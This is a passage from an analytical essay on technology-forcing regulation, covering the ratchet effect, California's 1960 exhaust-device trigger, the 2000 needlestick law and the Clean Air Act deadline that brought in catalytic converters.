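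The problem arises because the planner cannot promise to ignore what the factory reveals. A safety regulator who is free to tighten a standard cannot make that promise either. New Jersey's legislators went further and wrote into the law that success would bring a stricter rule. A fixed deadline removes this particular reason to hide progress, provided firms believe the government will neither move the date nor soften the standard.

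Laboratory experiments have produced the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) simulated a labour market in which firms could respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. Participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the market, and almost stopped doing so when there was. Regulators can take only limited comfort from this, because manufacturers can rarely switch regulators the way workers can leave an employer who keeps raising targets. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. According to *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020), the statistical tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

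### Rules that require the best available technology

American pollution law of the 1970s relied heavily on "best available technology" standards. These require a plant to install whatever controls are available, as long as the cost would not shut down the plant or the industry (Ackerman and Stewart, *Reforming Environmental Law*, 1988). A firm that invents a better filter changes what is available, so it may have to pay to install the filter in every plant it owns.

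Magat (1979) made this argument early, in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Innovation*. He reasoned that a firm that invented a new technology would have to install it in all its plants, including old ones, and so would spend more, and sooner, than it otherwise would. He added that officials were less likely to fine a firm that exceeded its pollution limit while using the technology they had specified than one that did so while using something new. This gives firms a reason to avoid new technology even if the rules never tighten.

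Magat also recognized that a mandate could benefit an inventor by greatly enlarging the market. He thought this benefit was highly unlikely to outweigh the drawbacks, because rivals could copy the technology and regulators were slow to require it. But this was a conjecture, and his formal theorems don't test it. They assume that no single firm can influence the rules it faces, which rules out a firm withholding a product to influence them.

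Ackerman and Stewart likewise argue that these standards spread established controls but "may actually discourage" the development of better ones. Of the twelve air-pollution studies they cite, seven found that conventional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way of achieving the same result, but these studies compare the costs of existing methods and do not measure lost inventions. Ackerman and Stewart acknowledge that other scholars, including Ashford, are more optimistic about the effect of such rules on innovation.

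The proposed remedy is a market in pollution permits. A firm that cleans up more than it has to can sell its spare permits, so it gains from an improvement even if no other plant adopts it. This raises v in the launch calculation.

### Carmakers and the regulator's next move

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied game theory to carmakers whose regulator sets a demanding standard but can relax it later. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), the industry has a reason to invest too little if the regulator does not know how inventive the industry could be. A regulator who sees no affordable technology will probably relax the standard, and cannot easily tell whether the firms tried and failed or never really tried.

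Yao treated the industry as a single decision-maker, while Puller modeled firms that compete. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms spend money on making compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the firms then compete for customers. Innovation leads the regulator to tighten the rule, which raises the innovator's own costs (the ratchet effect) but also raises its rivals' costs, perhaps by more.

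Puller worked out two numerical examples, one with a single firm and one with two rivals. He compared a regulator who is bound by the original standard with one who can change it. Innovation is measured in the model's own units, and the last column shows the share of the possible gain to society that the regulator achieves.

| Industry | Regulator | Cut in pollution per product | Innovation | Share of possible gain |
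|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Bound by the standard | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | Free to change it | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two rivals | Bound by the standard | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two rivals | Free to change it | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

When the regulator can respond, the single firm stops innovating, but the two rivals barely slow down. If one holds back, the other can move ahead and prompt a rule that hurts the firm that waited. Competition has less of this effect when each firm's progress leaks to the other. Innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% leaks, and it stops at 80%.

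Puller says that these results depend on the equations and numbers he chose, and he does not test them against real firms. They are best read as showing that competition can undo the ratchet effect, not that it usually does.

Rivals can also agree to hold back together. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit the effectiveness of their diesel emission controls. The technology uses a tank of fluid to neutralise nitrogen oxides, and a bigger tank cleans more exhaust but takes up boot space. The three companies agreed to keep the tanks small. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calculates that tanks on the European market averaged 16 litres, about 13 litres less than cars needed to comply. The companies' motive was probably different from the one in Yao's model, because the standard was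 already in force. Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that violating it together reduced the penalties each company could expect, partly because any member that reported the others would have been guilty too. The case still shows that large competitors can coordinate to withhold a technical improvement, which makes competition law a useful complement to safety rules.

### When a firm wants the mandate

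In the launch calculation, an incumbent holds back because c is larger than s. If the converted market would be more profitable than the ordinary one, the incumbent should show the regulator its technology and ask for a strict rule.

DuPont seems to have stood to gain from a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It was a leading producer of CFCs, but smaller producers had entered the market and prices were falling, so it had less to lose from a ban. It had also spent more than $400 million on replacements, while many smaller competitors were far behind. DuPont supported the limits in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, and announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Puller cites analysts who believe the company was trying to win back market share. That motive is an inference, because the scientific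 evidence of damage to the ozone layer could have led DuPont to the same decision.

Similarly, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerator designs and then lobbied for stricter energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive advantage.

The oil company Unocal disclosed its technology more selectively. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator research on how to make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and that November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's work. Unocal had not mentioned that it had applied for a patent, so the regulator set the standard without knowing that other refiners might have to pay Unocal to meet it. Unocal announced its claim in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, and courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from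 refiners that infringed the patent.

Strategic disclosure can benefit the public by bringing safer or cleaner products to market sooner. But a regulator who hears only from the best-placed firm may adopt a rule that suits that firm's product better than the public's needs.

### When a trigger should work

An availability trigger is most likely to work if at least one capable firm has little to lose from the mandate. In the example, an incumbent launches only if its ordinary business is worth less than about 66. Otherwise the mandate takes effect only if an entrant launches the product, or if incumbents distrust one another enough to race to launch it.

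No single value of the probability q would lead both the incumbent to launch and an entrant to develop the technology. The incumbent in the example would launch if q were below one in eight, because voluntary sales would outweigh the risk. An entrant that has to spend 20 on development needs q to be above one in four. A vague or unreliable trigger may therefore reassure firms that already have the technology while discouraging newcomers from developing it.

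A lighter duty has a similar drawback. Suppose shops only have to stock the safer variant, and this lowers s to 10 and c to 5. The incumbent now gains 9 by launching, and opponents have much less to fear. But the entrant's gain drops from 53 to 13, which no longer covers its development costs. A duty to stock therefore works better for a product that already exists than for one that someone still has to invent.

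The mandate should also start with an event that its opponents can't easily prevent. If it starts when a product passes a government test, a boycott of shops can't stop it, though opponents can still put pressure on the maker or the testers. Requiring products from several makers before the mandate starts also gives opponents less reason to block the first sale, because that sale no longer starts the mandate by itself. But the pressure then moves to the last maker needed, so the law works only if enough firms would gain from the mandate.

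A model by Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf offers some support for basing a standard on how many firms can meet it. In the model, a stricter pollution standard becomes more likely as more of the industry can comply. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020), this encourages development more effectively than a rule that ignores how many firms can comply. But if the regulator tightens the standard too readily, firms in a fiercely competitive industry may not develop the technology at all, even though more of them would adopt it once it existed. The two rival firms in Puller's model kept innovating under pressure, so the models differ on whether competition helps. One possible reason is that fierce competition leaves too little profit to repay the cost of development.

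Finally, entrants must believe that the mandate will follow. In the early 1970s, Dana and Echlin won approval from California's air regulator for devices that reduced exhaust fumes from cars already on the road. The state had the power to require such devices, but by 1974 it had not put the programme into effect. Magat reports that Dana claimed losses of $9 million and Echlin claimed $4.7 million, and that both joined a lawsuit to make the state enforce its rule.

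## When has waiting for a product to exist worked?

In 1960 California passed a law that would require exhaust controls once they were available, and by the autumn of 1965 carmakers were fitting them to almost all the new American cars they sold there. In 2000 the US Congress required employers to use safer medical needles where these were commercially available, and needle injuries in hospitals fell sharply the next year. Both duties, like New Jersey's, depended on somebody having made a safer product, but opponents could not block them by scaring a shopkeeper out of selling it.

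### Two devices and a one-year countdown

Los Angeles smog forms when unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight, and by the 1950s cars were a leading source of both. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, asked the county's lawyer whether it could require cars to carry emission controls. The lawyer replied that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline of early emission laws on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor. This meant carmakers could put off regulation for as long as they had no device to sell. Hahn wrote to them for years asking when one would be ready, and they kept replying that they were working on it.

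California's 1960 law let other companies supply the device by creating a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test and certify controls from anyone who applied. According to the board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961), the requirement would apply to new vehicles statewide within one year of the board certifying at least two devices, even if nobody had sold one yet.

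The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board had limited discretion over which devices to approve. It acknowledged in a resolution that the law directed it to approve any device that met the health department's emission standards and the board's own published criteria on matters such as cost and durability. The emission standards allowed 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide in the exhaust, about 80% and 60% less than in an uncontrolled car's. These were performance standards, so a device could use any method to meet them.

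The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* for 1964 records that four partnerships applied between February and September 1961. They included chemical companies, makers of car parts and a machinery manufacturer, but no carmakers. Time's *Autos* put their total spending at about $20 million. Three of the devices were catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to oxidise the fumes, and the fourth was an afterburner, which burned the fumes in a flame. The makers estimated that the devices would cost £18 to £43 installed, or roughly $50 to $120 at the time, according to Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*, a British trade report from July 1964.

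The board approved all four on 17 June 1964, which made exhaust controls compulsory on most 1966 models. It did not wait for perfect products. Its staff recommended the afterburner even though the makers had no adequate data on its durability beyond 12,000 miles, no firm servicing plan beyond the first year and no definite price. The staff report appears in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants’ Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a volume of official papers that the carmakers compiled for the US Supreme Court when several states sued them. Its papers on exhaust devices are authentic public records, but the carmakers chose them. They include the board's commendation of the four big manufacturers but none of the industry's internal memos.

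A stricter board could have postponed the duty by asking for more data, much as New Jersey's acting attorney general did by ruling that the Armatix pistol didn't qualify. With this kind of trigger, when the duty begins depends a good deal on how finished a product must be to count.

### Detroit finds its own devices

The carmakers had planned to take longer. In January 1964 their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), knew the board would probably soon approve two devices, but the association's engineering committee resolved that members should aim to comply only from the 1967 models. The association announced that goal in March. In an internal memo, the committee's secretary wrote of "holding the line" and suggested that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies could say they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 cars.

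On 12 August, eight weeks after the approvals, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors dropped this position and told the board that they would equip most of their 1966 models for California.

By March 1962, Chrysler had worked out that it could meet the standards with a leaner fuel mixture and changes to the ignition timing. It called these adjustments the Cleaner Air Package and applied for approval in July 1963. Ford applied in September 1964, and General Motors and American Motors in October, all after the outsiders' success. These three companies' systems pumped fresh air into the hot exhaust so that more of the fumes burned. The board approved Chrysler's package in November 1964 and the other three systems in July 1965.

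So the trigger seems to have brought exhaust controls forward by at least a year. The gain over having no law was probably larger, because the carmakers had chosen their 1967 target in response to California's standards. The first federal exhaust limits applied only from the 1968 models, and they used California's figures for larger engines.

Carmakers faced pressure from a large buyer as well as from the trigger. Early in 1964 Los Angeles County said it would buy only Chryslers with the Cleaner Air Package for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles, and Ford began fitting controls to some cars for county agencies. The county's purchases alone would probably not have put controls on most new cars, but they gave individual carmakers a reason to act without waiting for the rest of the industry.

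None of the four outside devices went into a new car. The carmakers preferred their own systems, or those they could get free of charge from one another. In September 1965 the board also made the outsiders' certificates for new cars valid only if state law required regular servicing of the devices. The legislature had just declined to require servicing, and the board doubted that the devices would still meet the standards after a year without it. By then, Chrysler's package was already going into 1966 models on the assembly line. The duty therefore remained even though the devices that had triggered it were no longer of practical use.

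In the earlier payoff model, the outsiders were entrants who invested in the hope of a captive market, and the incumbents took that market once the mandate arrived. California got its controls partly at the expense of companies that earned nothing from them on new cars. That would be hard to repeat. In 1967 the state's health department observed that the industry's rejection of outside technology had "removed much of the stimulus" for carmakers to develop devices further.

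It also affected which controls drivers got. The law required only a system that passed the test, so carmakers had a strong incentive to pick a cheap one. In November 1966 the Los Angeles County pollution agency reported test results for 532 of the new cars. More than half exceeded the limit for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide or both, and the agency expected essentially all the cars to fail by 50,000 miles. The standards did not yet limit nitrogen oxides, and the new cars emitted more of them than earlier models did. The county's pollution chief, Louis Fuller, thought the modest cut in hydrocarbons would make no noticeable difference to smog.

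Carmakers blamed poor maintenance. The board's director replied to critics that the cars came very close to the standards on average and emitted much less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than cars without controls. He and Fuller could both be right, since a car can fail a strict limit and still be cleaner than its predecessor. The law clearly put more of the cleaner cars on the road, but at first it improved the air less than the standards were meant to. Carmakers adopted catalytic converters only later, under the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970.

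The board also exempted about 2% of the American vehicles expected to sell as 1966 models because no workable control was available for them. The exempt models in the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* for 1965 include high-performance Fords and Chevrolets and a Cadillac ambulance, and the exempt foreign cars range from Datsun to Rolls-Royce. The exemptions let the requirement start for most cars without waiting for the most difficult engines. They also let a maker without a device keep selling the affected model for another year.

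### An agreement to share, and to wait

The delay might have been much longer if carmakers alone could have triggered the requirement. In 1955 the AMA's members had signed an agreement to license their emission-control technology to one another without royalties. Three suppliers outside the association also joined the agreement.

Sharing can spread a good device quickly, and some carmakers switched to Chrysler's cheaper package during the 1967 model year. But sharing also prevents a company from keeping its lead, which weakens the incentive to innovate in Puller's model.

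The carmakers also tried to coordinate their timing. In January 1958, the AMA's engineering committee endorsed a single announcement and a uniform adoption date for any device the industry chose, so that no company would gain a publicity advantage. When Chrysler said in November 1962 that it would test its package on cars in California, other members privately objected. In February 1964, Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers".

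The US Justice Department sued the association and its members in January 1969 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It alleged that they had agreed not to offer emission controls before certain dates and had tried to delay exhaust controls in California. That September the department accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree ended the cross-licensing agreement and barred the companies from exchanging emission-control technology or agreeing on joint publicity about it. The companies did not have to admit wrongdoing.

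A judge approved the settlement in October, over protests from California's attorney general and others, and sealed the grand jury's records. The Supreme Court later dismissed the related suits by the states. As a result, no court decided whether the carmakers had illegally conspired. The memos that became public are fairly strong evidence that the carmakers wanted to act together and wait until 1967, but weaker evidence that a good device was ready much earlier. Chrysler's package needed frequent tune-ups, and Ford had abandoned one type of catalytic converter in 1960 because it did not reduce carbon monoxide.

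Even if the carmakers did collude not to be first, California's trigger could still be met, because they had no such agreement with the outside companies that made the other four devices.

### The cars already on the road

California had much less success with older cars. Some fumes escape from the crankcase, the housing around the lower part of the engine, and a fairly simple valve can send them back into the engine to burn. Carmakers voluntarily fitted such systems to new California cars, starting with the 1961 models, for about $10 each. A research director at American Motors noted privately, however, that the timing of the announcement might slow regulation.

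In 1963 the legislature ordered most owners of older cars to fit a certified crankcase device too. They had to do this during 1965, in a month set by the last digit of their licence number, and from the end of that year the state would refuse to register a car without one. The law applied even to people who had no plans to buy another car.

Complaints came in before the main deadline because earlier rules covered some used cars. A witness told a legislative hearing in August 1964 that the board had received more than 20,000 complaints about some 4 million installed devices. That is only about one complaint per 200 devices, though the witness argued that many unhappy owners would not have complained. Drivers reported damaged engines, bad workmanship and excessive charges. The legislative committee found that the devices caused problems in used cars that they had not caused in new cars designed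 for them. The board mostly blamed mechanics for installing the devices incorrectly.

In December 1964, the state sent drivers a confusing leaflet with their registration forms that asked them to swear, under penalty of perjury, that their cars complied. Drivers protested immediately and got the law weakened, which the carmakers had not managed to do. Early in 1965 the legislature passed an emergency act that removed the criminal penalty for failing to refit a used car. That summer it cut the requirement back, so that owners of 1955 to 1962 models had to fit a crankcase device only when the car changed hands, and only in areas with an air pollution control district.

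The summer law also extended exhaust controls to used cars, but capped the price of a device at $65, including installation. This ruled out the afterburner, the only outside device the board had approved for used cars, which cost about $85 to $90. Fuller told legislators in March 1966 that another maker, Norris-Thermador, had apparently developed a device that could sell for $65. As he understood it, the company hesitated to spend millions of dollars on production, partly because the requirement would take effect only once two devices were approved, and partly because the legislature might change the rules again. The two-device condition had been easy to meet for new cars, which had four applicants, but it gave the lone applicant for used cars a reason to wait.

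Requiring two devices is meant to prevent one company from gaining a monopoly. The state later addressed that risk in another way. Its rules for used-car devices, as they stood in the California Health and Safety Code (2005), let a maker win certification only if it accepted one of two conditions. It could agree to whatever cross-licensing the state's air regulator considered necessary for adequate competition, until the regulator had certified at least two devices for the same class of car. Or, if its device was the only one on offer, it could agree to sell it at or below a price the regulator set after a public hearing. The regulator had to consider manufacturing costs when setting the price, which could not exceed $85 for a device on a 1955 to 1965 car or $35 for one that cut nitrogen oxides on a 1966 to 1970 car.

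A condition like this would have addressed one complaint about New Jersey's law, that the first approved gun maker could charge what it liked. It differs from the carmakers' agreement because a public body decides on the licensing, and only after the device exists. But the lower price will still make companies less willing to invest, and if it is too low they may not develop the device at all, as the $65 cap seems to have shown.

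California tried again with exhaust devices for used cars and still made installation depend on certification, according to *California Retrofit Emission Control Program* (2021). One programme covered 1955 to 1965 models and another covered 1966 to 1970 models. These were apparently the markets that Dana and Echlin, whose devices were already approved, were still waiting for in 1974.

### Safer needles in hospitals

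A nurse who pricks a finger on a used needle can catch HIV or hepatitis from the patient. By the 1990s manufacturers were selling needles with a shield that slides over the point after use, or a spring that pulls the needle back into the syringe. Hospitals were slow to buy them because they cost more than ordinary needles, and because the staff suffered most of the harm rather than the hospital.

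The federal Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of November 2000 changed the workplace rules on diseases carried in blood. Employers whose staff risked exposure had to review their safety plans each year and record that they had considered and adopted "appropriate commercially available and effective safer medical devices". They also had to consult front-line staff on which devices to choose, and most had to keep a log of injuries. The revised rules took effect in April 2001.

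"Commercially available" is a mild availability trigger. Shielded and retracting needles were already on sale, so the duty applied to existing products from the start. If a better needle came out in 2004, employers would consider it at their next annual review, without an official having to announce the start of a countdown. The word "appropriate" also let a hospital keep using an ordinary needle for any procedure where the safer one would not work. Employers could abuse that freedom, but it removed the fear that one unsuitable product would become compulsory everywhere.

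Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012) tested the law's effect in *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act*, a short report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared rates of percutaneous (through-the-skin) injuries before and after the law passed, using records of nearly 24,000 injuries at 85 hospitals from 1995 to 2005. Rates had been tending upwards before the law. They fell by about 38% in 2001 and stayed well below the earlier level through 2005.

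The same group looked at adoption in *Issues in Understanding the Impact of the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act on Hospital Sharps Injuries* (2013). The share of injuries that involved safety devices nearly tripled while the overall injury rate fell. This would be expected if hospitals were using many more of the devices, since some people get hurt before the shield is in place. The share is only an indirect measure of adoption, because it is based on devices involved in injuries, not devices that hospitals bought. The fall of more than a third also held whether the researchers divided injuries by staff, beds or admissions. They estimated that it amounted to more than 100,000 fewer injuries a year nationwide.

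The study has no comparison group, because the federal law applied to the whole country at once. Other policies were changing too. California had passed its own needle law in 1998, more than a dozen states had followed by the end of 2000, and federal workplace inspectors had received tougher instructions in November 1999. The speed of the fall is also a little puzzling, since the federal rules did not take effect until April 2001. Some hospitals may have switched early because of the state laws or because they expected the federal one. In that case, legislation still accounts for much of the fall, but the federal act accounts for less of it.

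The data also depend on workers reporting their injuries, and many don't. If workers had become less willing to report in 2001, the true drop would be smaller than the data show. But the new duty to keep an injury log should have encouraged reporting. The researchers say that their data cannot prove cause and effect. Still, a large, sudden and lasting fall in injuries, just as safety devices became more common, is better evidence for a mandate than anything available for smart guns.

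### Who could start the duty, and who could stop it

| Law | What started the duty | Who bore the cost | Who could block the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey handguns, 2002 | One delivery to a dealer in any state, once the attorney general accepted the gun | Gun makers, dealers and buyers who wanted ordinary guns | Makers who held back, or anyone who could scare off the few willing dealers |
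| California new cars, 1960 | State approval of two devices from any company | Carmakers, and buyers through the price of the car | The board, or applicants who gave up |
| California used-car exhausts, 1965 | State approval of two devices under a price cap | Car owners | Any maker whose device was needed to reach two |
| US medical needles, 2000 | A suitable product on the market | Hospitals and other employers | Nobody easily, since safer needles were already on sale |

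California's carmakers had at least as much power over sales as the protesters outside American gun shops, because they controlled the assembly lines and kept outsiders' devices off every new car. But the duty still took effect, because it depended on a certificate, not a sale. If the duty under the 1960 law had begun only after a carmaker sold a car with an exhaust control, the AMA's policy of moving together might have delayed it for years.

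California's rules also burdened buyers less than New Jersey's. A Californian buying a 1966 Ford paid somewhat more and might have needed extra tune-ups, but could still buy the car, whereas a New Jersey gun buyer stood to lose almost every model in the shop. Californians had also asked for action on smog. CalMatters' *The women behind California’s landmark vehicle emissions law* describes how a group of Beverly Hills mothers, Stamp Out Smog, built a coalition of more than 400 organisations and helped to get the 1960 law passed. One of the founders, Margaret Levee, then sat on the board that certified the devices. But public support had limits, as the pink leaflets showed when drivers had to pay for changes to cars they already owned.

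Needle makers had little reason to fear the law. It put no duty on them, and a company that sold ordinary needles could sell hospitals a safer, more expensive version instead. In the payoff model, this new market was probably worth more to the company than the one it lost. The buyers were hospitals, large organisations that inspectors could visit, and the safer needles protected the nurses who used them. Gun owners who distrusted the electronics in smart guns had no such reason to welcome the safer product.

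These differences make it hard to say how much the wording of the trigger mattered by itself. Gun owners would have disliked New Jersey's ban just as much if a state certificate had triggered it. California's two attempts are a closer comparison, because the state, the pollution and some of the companies were the same. Approval of two devices triggered the requirement for new cars within four years. For used cars, the state set the same condition plus a $65 price cap, and by March 1966 there was still no device that anyone could buy.

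## Did a fixed deadline speed up the catalytic converter?

California's 1960 law took effect only once outsiders had built working devices, but the federal Clean Air Act of 1970 set fixed deadlines. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% a year later, although nobody yet knew how. By 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a device the big carmakers had left unused since the 1950s.

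The deadline very probably put converters on cars years before carmakers would have fitted them on their own, though it did not deliver the full 90% cuts on time. Critics sometimes count the converter among the mandates that backfired, because many cars of the period ran badly and Congress postponed the limits, but that judgment is too harsh.

### What lead does to a converter

Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide come from fuel that the engine doesn't burn completely, while nitrogen oxides form when the engine's heat causes nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe, typically containing a ceramic core coated with a thin layer of a metal such as platinum. The gases react on the metal's surface without using up the metal.

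The "two-way" converters of 1975 turned carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water, as Hagerty's *Fifty years ago, the government decided to clean up car exhaust* explains. The "three-way" converters of the early 1980s also broke down nitrogen oxides. They work well only if the engine mixes air and fuel very precisely, which required oxygen sensors and small computers.

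Refiners used to add lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. The lead coats the metal in a converter and keeps the exhaust gases from reaching it. Even small amounts can raise emissions. Judge Leventhal's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court case about the deadline, includes estimates for one Chrysler. Raising the lead in its fuel from 0.03 to 0.05 grams a gallon increased estimated hydrocarbon emissions by about 7% and carbon monoxide by about 10% after only 4,000 miles.

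Oil companies had little reason to distribute unleaded petrol while no car needed it, and carmakers could hardly sell cars that needed a fuel few stations stocked. In December 1972 the EPA resolved this with a second fixed deadline, which required petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead a gallon to be generally available by July 1974. Texaco doubted that it could keep lead below 0.07 grams in the petrol it delivered to service stations, because unleaded fuel picked up lead on the way from the refinery. The EPA also required drivers of new cars with converters to use unleaded fuel, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

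The 1970 Act could not have brought in converters without this rule. Converters therefore arrived quickly in large part because there were two deadlines, one for the cars and one for the fuel.

### A limit that nobody could meet

The EPA turned the 90% cuts into limits of 0.41 grams a mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. The National Research Council notes that carmakers could meet these performance standards with any technology, including a different kind of engine.

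Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, warned Congress in 1970 that with existing technology Ford could not go on making cars after 1 January 1975. According to the law professor Ann Carlson in Resilience's *How California's war on smog…* (2026), Eugene Houdry, an engineer known for his work in oil refining, had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s. Congress was therefore relying on a device that already existed, but it was known not to work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tried it in freezing cold or great heat.

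In a July 1971 progress report to Congress, which General Motors and the other carmakers later reprinted in their court papers, the EPA acknowledged that nobody had identified the final system for 1975 or any technology that would meet the 1976 limit. Informal industry estimates of the initial cost for 1975 ranged from $80 to $600 a car, which mostly shows how little anyone knew. The 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides was especially hard to meet because burning fuel more completely, the main way to reduce hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, tends to produce more nitrogen oxides.

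The same report contains the earliest sign that the deadline was working. Carmakers told the EPA that they had greatly increased their research since the Act passed, and within six months their laboratories were reporting lower emissions. Although they had an interest in appearing to try, they had little reason to exaggerate their results, because they were also telling the agency that they doubted they could succeed.

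### The request for another year

Congress had provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the delay was essential to the public interest, the companies had made every good-faith effort to meet them, and the companies could show that the technology was not available. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to not contradict the finding that the technology was unavailable.

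Volvo applied in March 1972. International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, rejected all five applications in May.

His staff had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to meet them. The EPA therefore predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor."

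The answer depended heavily on that factor. For Ford, the EPA used an average of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons a mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles with the EPA's factor and pass easily, but it would emit 0.75 with the academy's and fail. Part of the gap may come from the EPA's assumption that owners would replace the converter once. The agency had even less data for General Motors, which had not tested the EPA's preferred system. It estimated how General Motors cars without a converter would perform with one that other manufacturers, mainly Ford, had tested.

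The companies challenged the EPA's decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges agreed that the agency could base its decision on a prediction, since engineers would keep improving their designs in the two years before production. But they held that the agency had to show its method was reliable, and Judge Leventhal found several of its assumptions doubtful.

The court also compared the harm each mistake could do. George Allen, an EPA official on the panel that heard the companies, had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal to delay by relaxing the limits later, but could not undo a mistaken delay because companies would have relied on it. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits later would hurt the company most prepared to meet them, which in 1972 was Ford. Cleaner cars at the time accelerated less well and cost more, so if the government lowered the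 standard to suit a rival that was behind, the leader would be stuck with the worse car.

The National Academy of Sciences expected a one-year delay, by contrast, to have only a small effect on total pollution. The limits for 1974 models were already 80% below an uncontrolled car's emissions for hydrocarbons and 69% below for carbon monoxide.

The court sent the question back to the EPA, which suspended the limits in 1973 and set weaker interim ones for 1975. Allen's worry about mistaken delays looks better in hindsight, because the extra year was the first of several. Leventhal had expected it to act as a "safety valve" that would make it easier to hold firm in 1976.

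### Converters arrive anyway

The postponement might have kept converters off the 1975 models if California had not asked the EPA for a waiver to set limits for that year strict enough to require them. Ruckelshaus agreed. Carlson quotes him as wanting "continued momentum" towards installing converters while reducing the risks of introducing them everywhere at once. In 1967, when Congress first allowed California to have its own standards, Senator George Murphy of California had said the state could "act as a testing agent" for the country, according to the National Research Council.

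Carlson thinks histories of the converter give California too little credit. The sequence of events partly supports her, because California was the country's largest car market and kept a 1975 deadline after the federal government had postponed its own. But carmakers also installed converters in cars sold in other states. Almost all carmakers adopted the technology when the 1975 standards took effect, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator.

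Timing probably explains part of this. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, and the 1975 models would start leaving the factories in 1974. By the time the EPA granted the delay, companies had spent more than two years developing converters and had to settle their plans for 1975. A deadline can therefore have much of its effect even if the government later relaxes it, as long as firms have to commit money before they know about the change.

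### Why the firms spent the money

A carmaker that missed the deadline could not legally sell its cars, but nobody expected the government to close the industry. Iacocca said in 1972 that refusing to suspend the deadline would shut Ford and put 800,000 people out of work. Leventhal thought the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its power to stop sales, because about one American job in seven depended on cars. Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the Act, had told colleagues that Congress would step in if a shutdown was near.

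The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave nevertheless argue that the threat was credible enough to matter. According to the summary of their argument in *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007), the EPA could not keep granting delays because that took an act of Congress. Carmakers lobbied Congress, but they could not count on winning in time.

The same carmakers faced a similar deadline for airbags. In 1970 federal safety regulators ordered them to protect front-seat passengers automatically, in effect with airbags, by July 1973, but these regulators could postpone the deadline themselves. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, report that airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to politics and procedure, and argue that neither technology was much harder or more expensive than the other. Lee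 and colleagues doubt this, because introducing a first working system is little evidence of how difficult it was for carmakers and their suppliers to develop the technology fully. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a deadline is weaker when regulators can postpone it.

General Motors and Ford invested heavily, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the law. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) suggests this and attributes the doubt to the few options Congress had left the agency, according to Köhler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*. Taking away the EPA's power to grant long delays made the deadline firmer, but it also left the agency with a penalty so severe that a company might reasonably doubt the EPA would impose it.

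The threat was more believable against one company than against all of them. The EPA maintained that it could refuse a suspension as long as the industry could meet "basic demand" for new cars, even if some models disappeared. The court was inclined to agree, at least for passenger cars. A company that fell behind while its rivals complied could lose sales to them. This would have frightened a small manufacturer more than General Motors, since Leventhal expected the government to lower the standard if any of the three biggest companies failed to meet it.

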